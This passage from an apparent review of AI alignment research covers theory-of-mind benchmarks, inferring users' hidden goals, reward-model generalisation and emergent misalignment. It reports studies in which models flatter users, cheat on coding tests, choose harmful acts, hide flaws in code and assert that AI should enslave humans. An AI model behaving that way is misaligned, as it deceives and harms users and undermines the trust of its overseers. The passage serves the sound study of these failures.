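The choice of assumption matters even with unlimited data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general infer only which action the person prefers in each situation. If the person is Boltzmann rational, the observer can also estimate how much they value the alternatives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement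 Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the conclusions become faulty.

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Human text, including novels, advice columns and complaints about colleagues, is full of judgements that rest on these assumptions. That is probably why a chatbot would not suppose that the student wanted to miss the deadline. Relying on such judgements is also a reason to expect trouble where people disagree, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

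### Tests of false belief

To work out what people want, a model often has to know what they believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others "theory of mind", and they usually test it with false-belief stories. In the best-known one, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then Anne moves it. A child who understands that Sally still believes the object is where she left it will say she will look there.

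In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on stories about false beliefs and concluded that the best models performed like nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by changing Kosinski's stories slightly. In one original story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman's changes removed the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed.

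Models may have seen the classic stories many times in training, so Kosinski's later work used forty new tasks from a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old. Strachan and colleagues assembled a wider set of tests, which *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes as covering false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony.

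Those results are now out of date. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was and 0% to its true location. GPT-4o gave the believed location between 43% and about 77%, depending on the version of the story.

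In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn repeated the older tests on GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models answered almost every question about the Sally-Anne stories correctly. They also did nearly perfectly on stories that depend on implied meaning, such as white lies, jokes and sarcasm, and their few errors on these were understandable. In one story, a boy spills flour everywhere while cleaning the kitchen, and his father walks in and says how clean it is. Two models considered that the father might be sarcastic but decided he had not yet seen the mess.

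De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the models might have been trained on his published ones. The models handled most of these well but failed two types. GPT-5 got half marks on one and zero on the other, and the other three models got zero on both. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. That was wrong, presumably because the flower was in plain view when Adu came back.

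This looks like a memorised pattern overriding the details of the story. De Haan and colleagues disagree, since pattern-matching would not explain why the models improved on so many other tests. They think these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) supports a similar explanation for older models. Pi and colleagues changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. If that is the whole problem, a model should succeed once the story says that the character recognises the contents, whereas a model that only matches familiar stories would still fail.

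### Knowing a belief and using it

*SimpleToM*, a test by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), measures whether models use what they infer about a person's beliefs. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories set in places such as shops and hospitals. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. The model is asked three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, when told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

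| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould, but it scores below 50% on the third question. That is worse than chance, so its errors are systematic. Models tend to judge people as if those people knew everything the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when it reasoned step by step.

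Models often have the ability, since a reminder can bring it out. When Gu and colleagues repeated a model's own earlier answer about awareness in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o still reached only 42.2% on judging. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped any of the three models they tested.

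Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as capable under the DeepMind test for goal misgeneralisation, because a better prompt was enough to correct its errors. But those errors do not show that it was pursuing a different goal. The simplest description is that it failed to apply something it knew.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied the gap between recognising what someone knows and applying that understanding in three smaller open models. In their set-up, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's score on judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%, so a method that helps a model apply its understanding of a belief in one task can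 hurt it in another. Saxena and colleagues add that a successful reminder does not prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge, since the reminder supplies some of it.

### From answering to acting

An assistant has to understand a person and use that understanding to choose actions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared these two skills. In one version of the test, a model was given a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room, and had to achieve it by moving people and objects between rooms. In the other, it read a story in which the same things happened and answered questions about who believed what.

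GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 acting tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But its success varied more than theirs when the researchers moved the same problem to a new setting, such as from a hotel to a military base. On tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 did about equally well at acting and answering questions, so its score on questions was a fair guide to how it would act. Question scores were a poor guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose odds of success at acting were about an eighth of its odds at answering.

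*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game instead of familiar stories. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. For example, one might be a nurse and the other a gardener, with the words "syringe", "spade", "gloves" and "house". If both know both professions, "gloves" is the natural choice. If only the nurse knows both, the nurse should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of anything medical. If neither knows the other's profession, both should fall back on the common word, "house".

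Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so only about 20 to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. Usually the better-informed player failed to account for its partner's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini did poorly unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. The expected answer in that last situation is debatable, but the errors in the second are clear and resemble those in SimpleToM.

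Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, pass story-based false-belief tests. They found a group of components in the middle of the network that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components respond when the representation is an out-of-date photograph, which has no beliefs, and in tasks that use no natural language. This range is evidence against pure memorisation. It also means that a model can pass the test by detecting that a representation is out of date, without any machinery specific to minds and without working out what the character wants. Sahin and colleagues leave open that such machinery exists as well.

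Success on many kinds of task is better evidence of a transferable ability than a high score on one kind of story. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task and found very uneven performance, with persistent weaknesses in particular areas.

### Finding goals the user left out

*Do You Even Know What I Want?*, a November 2026 study of hidden intent, directly tested whether models can infer what people want. In one example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

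The experiments used 500 puzzles from five standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing satellites. The simulated person had two to six goals, and the model received an incomplete list of them. It also saw the plan the person expected it to follow, which was based on false beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to name all the person's goals. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a step in the plan might reveal a goal, serve only as a means to one, or result from a mistaken belief.

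Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest open model tested, found 75% of the missing goals in a puzzle about planetary rovers and named the exact set of missing goals in 56% of cases. In a puzzle about satellites, it found 55% of the missing goals but named the exact set in only 15% of cases, compared with 8% for Gemma-4-26B.

In a second experiment, the models questioned another language model that played the person and knew the true goals. The answers raised Gemma's share of fully correct sets of goals from 18% to 55% in the blocks task, but Qwen's share in the rovers task fell slightly, from 56% to 52%. One reason may be that the models began to invent goals. With the most comparable prompts, the share of Qwen's responses that included at least one invented goal rose from an average of 11% to 36%.

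These numbers warrant some caution because the simulated person sometimes gave false answers and often listed the goals outright, which left the model little to infer. The puzzles are also very different from ordinary conversation, and the study included none of the leading commercial models. Even so, a model that found most of the missing goals often failed to find all of them, and an assistant that satisfies three of a customer's four wishes may still trigger the overdraft.

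### Comfort in place of help

People who ask for advice may want practical help, sympathy or both. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often models supply the wrong one. In one example, a scared user who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply acknowledges the fear and says to file for unemployment benefits today. A reply that offers only reassurance misses the user's goal of learning what to do.

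Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models by hand. They judged whether each reply would still be a proper answer without its purely supportive sentences. In 130 of the scenarios, some hard fact ruled out the obvious answer, and in half of these the user was also distressed. In another 35, the user was distressed and wanted only sympathy, so the failure was to offer solutions. Independent raters who scored a sample of the replies largely agreed with Ariel and Laban.

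| Model | Reassurance displaced practical help | Problem-solving displaced sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

The first kind of failure has nearly disappeared from the stronger models. The rate for GPT-4o-mini's successor, GPT-5.4-mini, fell to 2.3%. But a low score in one column does not show that a model can tell what a user wants. A model that always assumed people wanted solutions would make the folder assistant's error of applying one prior everywhere, yet it would score 0% in the first column and badly in the second. DeepSeek-V3's results tend towards this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% in both columns, which is much better evidence that it distinguishes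 the two kinds of user, though 35 scenarios are a small sample.

The failure also differs from flattery. In a separate experiment, human raters scored 80 replies to complex requests that put little social pressure on the model. They judged 28 flattering or too accommodating and 6 displaced, and only 3 were both.

Ariel and Laban distinguish displacement from goal misgeneralisation because displacement requires no distribution shift. Their scores cannot show whether a model misread the user or understood and comforted them anyway. They cite Cheng and colleagues' finding that models underestimated how often people want information rather than reassurance, which would suggest that the models misread users. But "What should I do first?" is hardly ambiguous, so some of the failures probably come from a learned habit of reassuring people.

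Training can weaken that habit of reassuring people instead of helping them. AI judges scored replies from OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, in the scenarios that combined distress with a hard fact. After pretraining, 52.3% of replies offered reassurance in place of help, and the rate was the same after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It fell to 13.8% after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

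## What fine-tuning teaches beyond its examples

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it can change a model's behaviour on requests quite unlike the fine-tuning examples. This can be useful, as when InstructGPT followed instructions in French. It can also spread unwanted behaviour to situations where nobody thought to check for it.

### What reward models learned to prefer

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad study of how well fine-tuning generalises. To learn how a reward model might judge work that is too difficult for people to check, they fine-tuned reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, across 69 such distribution shifts. Each model read an instruction and two responses and had to pick the response that followed the instruction better, so guessing would score 50%.

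Many of the shifts were simply large. LLaMA-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, learned to judge answers to Python programming tasks and then judged answers about US history correctly 84% of the time. To say how good that is, one has to know how well the model could have done. Clymer and colleagues therefore defined a measure called elicitation:

elicitation = S / T

S is the model's accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, and T is its accuracy after training on at most 650 examples from the new task. In the history test elicitation was 87%, which implies a T of about 97%. T serves the same purpose as the capability check in the DeepMind test for goal misgeneralisation. When S is low, a low T means the model lacks the skill, and a high T means it has the skill but is judging the responses by something else.

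Clymer and colleagues tested for this with other shifts. They trained models on ordinary instructions and exam questions, then tested them on cases where following the instruction conflicts with something that usually goes with it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. The reward models tended to prefer the disobedient answer. They also preferred accurate answers when explicitly instructed to prefer inaccurate ones, and they favoured common human misconceptions. T was close to 100% on most of the shifts, so lack of ability does not explain these results.

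Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour responses that sound like a character from internet text, rather than to judge whether a response follows the instruction. For example, a character who is offered $100 to shout will probably shout. The best evidence is a comparison with a crude rule that needs no fine-tuning: choose whichever response is more predictable to the pretrained model. The fine-tuned LLaMA-30B made the same choice as this rule on 70% of the test cases, but gave the right answer on only 66%.

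It is less clear why this happened. If the models had learned to use predictability as a cue, they should have relied on it more after training on data where it worked better, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning makes models rely on features that are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak too. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probes. Methods that read the answer from a model's internal representations helped somewhat, but the best was still close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts.

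LLaMA-30B is now a very old model, but later work supports the idea that pretraining influences what a reward model prefers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They started from an earlier finding about how two reward models scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, favoured versions of "Freedom". Across the ten models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher. The pretrained models already differed in the same way.

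Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. Most of the difference between Llama and Gemma disappeared only after roughly 100,000 human comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Presumably few of those comparisons bear on whether love is better than freedom, so the pretrained model's leaning remains.

Current reward models also generalise poorly outside their training distribution, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). It reports a test in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut accuracy to about 66%. *RM-Distiller* (2026) found that a standard reward model relied on superficial patterns in a test of bias, but that one that had learned from a stronger language model was much more robust.

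### When the right answer is always A

In the option-A experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested models that produce answers, unlike reward models, which only judge them. They turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice training questions with four options. One version shuffled the options, and the other always put the correct answer at A. Models earned reward for choosing the correct option and formatting their response correctly, but never for their reasoning. In the second version, "solve the problem" and "choose A" earn exactly the same reward, so the training is strictly ambiguous between them.

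The test used 135 new questions with shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% of them right, compared with 82% without the biased training, and chose A 94% of the time instead of 26%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is what guessing would achieve.

Some of these models could still do the maths. An AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer and then chose a wrong option on 66% of the questions. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this on only 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. But after training on shuffled options, the rates were 6% and zero, so the biased training caused the behaviour.

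This is goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because every reward was correct and the models were able to do the intended task, but they competently did something else. It is also one of the clearest cases found in language models. Yet the larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems under the same rewards. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model that collapsed has 8 billion parameters. The training data was consistent with more than one goal, and different models learned different ones.

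The habit of choosing A also spread to questions unrelated to maths. On 50 exam questions in subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A between 72% and 80% of the time after biased training, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues also gave it a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the results with the harmful act as option A might have concluded that maths training had made the model malicious.

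Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options restored some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions.

When a program checks a model's answers during training, the model has to put each answer where the program can find it. This is similar to putting every right answer at A, except that developers do it deliberately. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its final answer in a box, a standard piece of mathematical typesetting, and tested whether it would put the answer after four hash signs instead when asked. Before training, 95% of its responses followed this request. After training, the rate was between 35 and 74 percentage points lower in four of the five runs and 2.5 points higher in the fifth. Nearly all the responses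 that ignored the request used a box, and rewording the request did not help.

Here the model no longer follows a plain instruction. "Use the format the user asks for" and "use a box" fit the training equally well, and the reward was correct under both. The five runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance can affect which goal a model learns. Only training on boxes caused this failure. Models trained to use hash signs still used a box at least 99% of the time when asked, perhaps because boxes were already the more natural format for Qwen.

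### Agreement as a proxy goal

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can arise in the same way. If the users in a training set are usually right, "agree with the user" earns the same reward as "agree with the user when they are right" and becomes a proxy goal. If raters reward flattery even when the user is wrong, the resulting sycophancy is specification gaming instead.

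In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a data set that isolates the proxy. In every training example, the user proposes a correct solution to a maths problem, and the model learns to praise the user before solving it. The researchers then test how often the model confirms incorrect solutions. The models did learn to confirm them, but how widely depended on the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the user's message) used in training. Because praising a correct solution is harmless, this is a fair example of goal misgeneralisation from sound feedback.

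Clymer and colleagues included four tests of sycophancy among their probes. One of them, on mimicking a user's mistakes, was difficult enough to be included in the 15 shifts in their final benchmark. A reward model that fails such a test despite correctly labelled training data has misgeneralised. This can lead to specification gaming in a chatbot trained on its scores, because the faulty feedback can teach the chatbot to flatter users.

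### Insecure code and general malice

Training examples do reward a proxy goal, but models can also learn things that appear nowhere in their examples, which surprised researchers much more. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving harmful advice.

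Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, an AI judge rated 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, the figure was about 50%. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original experiments found only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions chosen in advance.

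Three control experiments help explain the result. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, so training on code was not the cause. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly malicious. In the most informative control, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

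Training taught more than "write insecure code", because the user's reason for wanting the code affected the resulting misalignment. That reason changed the apparent intention behind the code. An assistant that hides a flaw in the work of someone who trusts it is probably malicious, while one that writes flawed code for a security teacher is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent causes the misalignment.

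Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence could be. In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the assistant it is imitating being malicious. A malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its answers, and a well-meaning one would include a flaw by accident in 1% of its answers. The malicious assistant is therefore 50 times as likely to give a flawed answer, so two flawed answers shift the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so even 6,000 examples would leave the odds unchanged.

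This agrees with Marks and colleagues' view that later training selects among characters learned in pretraining. It also explains an odder result. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question was formatted like the training data. The sequences are harmless in themselves, but they contain clues about who might have written them.

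### Does the model infer a character?

Later experiments found that models trained in the legitimate-purpose control can still give misaligned answers to some prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they presented the same questions as class material and noted that the request was for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had likewise found that telling models trained on the legitimate-purpose data "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" caused some misalignment.

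The simplest version of the intent hypothesis implies that a model trained on helpful examples should have no malice to bring out. Dubiński and colleagues propose that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. In another of their experiments, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were poisoned fish recipes and the rest were harmless. The model answered the standard questions normally, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The legitimate purpose of the helpful examples may therefore have confined some of the misalignment to classroom-like requests instead of preventing it. It still greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, which the intent hypothesis explains well.

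Nadaf looked for a representation of reckless character inside Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggested that the model had a shared representation of reckless character before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed this representation from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

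These results are strong, but they come from a single model, and the removal also stopped it from learning the narrow task. Nadaf did not reproduce the effect of the legitimate-purpose control in the model's answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference did appear in the first training step, which pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose. At this model size, the inferred intention seems to have been a weak influence among several.

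In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found internal features linked to villainous characters. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They traced the features to stories of villains and domination in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on those human-written stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Training a model on stories about a villain therefore appears to have a different effect from training it to give the villain's replies as the assistant.

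Several groups reject the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data gives a model a general evil character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm spreads to prompts that are similar to the training data. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data in the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to answer closer prompts more maliciously, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. When they rewrote training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

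They also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. The fine-tuned models were less malicious in contexts less like the training data, while the instructed models showed no consistent pattern. This is good evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character everywhere. A change of character could still play a part, because it could itself be stronger in contexts that resemble the training data, as it was with the poisoned fish. Similarity alone also does not obviously explain why training on the same code does so much less harm when a teacher has asked for it.

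Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, propose that misalignment comes from training a model to contradict its own beliefs. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. With maths training, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more absurd. The models wrote the false answers when asked, but still assigned more probability to the true answer when given a choice.

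In a second experiment they taught the model one falsehood at a time, using two kinds of data set. The first came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The second described a whole world in which the falsehood was true. The second data set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 falsehoods, and models trained on it tended to believe the falsehood more. Among models trained on the first data set, the more a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it became.

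This could also explain the result of the legitimate-purpose control. Presenting flawed code as a solution contradicts what the model has learned about code, but supplying it on request does not. This explanation may be compatible with the one about character. Someone who keeps asserting what they know to be false is a liar, so training a model to contradict what it has learned could also indicate what kind of character it is learning to play. Dishonesty was one of the three traits that increased most among those Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tracked inside the models.

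Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think that the fine-tuning disrupts the model's usual character without replacing it with a coherent new one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave a wide variety of answers and often failed to name their developer. The models also became little better than chance at recognising summaries they had written. Training a model to recognise its own summaries before the harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment fairly consistently, while training it with random labels increased misalignment. One result close to the original experiment does not fit this explanation well. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly, unless the question asked for an answer in code.

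Some of the evidence on all sides may also be weaker than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, much of that sudden recovery disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

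Fine-tuning probably does shift something like character, but the shift is patchy and depends on context. We cannot explain the results of the legitimate-purpose control in the GPT models by the content of the examples alone, or the fish by a single switch from good to evil.

### Emergent misalignment and the strict definition

Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because emergent misalignment produces diffuse harm that serves no particular goal. Goal misgeneralisation also requires correct feedback by definition, which is a more basic reason to exclude the insecure code case. If the developers want an assistant that writes safe code, then 6,000 examples of code with hidden flaws are wrong feedback.

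If developers wanted a model that writes insecure code, for instance to test their defences, the examples would be right and the praise for Nazis would be an unintended side effect. But the definition also requires the model to pursue some other goal competently, and a model that gives malicious answers to a fifth of the questions and ordinary answers to the rest is not doing well at any obvious goal. The same applies to the legitimate-purpose models. Their feedback was correct, since users had asked for flawed code, but an occasional hostile remark in a classroom setting does not amount to a goal.

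The false answers about maths and trivia are also wrong feedback. A more worrying possibility is that correct feedback could do similar damage. Companies also fine-tune models on news that contradicts what the models learned earlier, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update and a false one look the same to a model that believes neither. Their experiments used only false facts, so the effect of true ones remains to be tested.

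Emergent misalignment is therefore related to goal misgeneralisation but is not an instance of it. In both, the training examples do not determine what the model learns from them. The option-A models could learn from correct answers which position to choose, and GPT-4o could learn from code examples what sort of assistant it was.

### Predicting how far a lesson spreads

Two studies from October 2026 tried to predict, before training, how fine-tuning would generalise beyond its examples. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained separate copies of four open models, each copy on one value, using either pairs of better and worse responses or example answers. They then measured how each copy's behaviour changed on all 66 values. Their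 main comparison covers the 49 values with enough data for both methods.

The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is how strongly the original model's choices supported a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is the figure after training on another value, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if support rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

The score is the share of the possible change that happened. For example, if training on one value raises support for another from 0.6 to 0.7, a quarter of the way to 1, the score is 0.25. If support falls from 0.6 to 0.45, a quarter of the way to 0, the score is −0.25.

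Liu and colleagues then asked whether the similarity between two values predicts how much training on one affects the other. Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods that compared the model's internal activations as it read responses supporting or opposing each value reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse.

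A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. The 0.05 figure is perhaps more useful, because companies choose values by discussing descriptions of them, and those descriptions give almost no indication of what else will change. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect few people would have predicted from the word "empathetic".

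Zhao and colleagues studied how a behaviour spreads from one context to others. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users, or cheat on coding tests. The goblin behaviour comes from an incident at OpenAI, in which training rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and a chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 models.

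They scored how narrowly each behaviour spread by taking its rate under the training prompt and subtracting its average rate under other prompts. A high score means that the behaviour stayed mostly confined to the training prompt. They hypothesised that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody specifies anything else, and that this persona influences all the others. If so, a behaviour should spread more widely the closer its training prompt is to the default.

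Before any training, they measured how close each prompt was to the default by comparing the model's average activations under the two. Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also moved a "playful" prompt closer to the default by training the model to respond the same way under both. Sycophancy learned under the playful prompt then spread much more widely, and its narrowness score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Matching the playful prompt to other personas also broadened the spread, but less.

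"Persona" may be too strong a word here. The measurement shows how far a prompt shifts the model's internal state on ordinary web text, and that shift could reflect the prompt's wording or style as well as any character. A simpler interpretation is that what the model learns in one context carries over to others it represents similarly, which is close to what Li and colleagues found for emergent misalignment.

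On either reading, the prompt used in training affects how widely behaviour spreads. "You are a helpful assistant" was among the prompts from which it spread most widely, and developers often fine-tune under similarly generic prompts. This helps both good lessons and proxy goals carry over to new situations. Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut the rate of cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

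## When agents know the task but do not act on it

In the option-A experiment, some models solved the maths problem but then chose a wrong option, so they had the knowledge they needed and acted on something else. Writers on AI risk were arguing about this gap between knowledge and motivation long before chatbots existed, often using imaginary genies as examples. Experiments on working agents can now test parts of the argument. Here, a model knows what a user wants if it can state it correctly, either in its own reasoning or when asked.

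### The genie knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that a very capable AI, clever enough to realise what its makers meant, would not necessarily do it. Programmers have to write a system's goal before the system is clever, using their incomplete understanding of human values. That goal keeps driving the system even after it understands those values perfectly. The system might work out that its makers would have preferred a different goal, but it would act on this only if its existing goal gave it a reason to.

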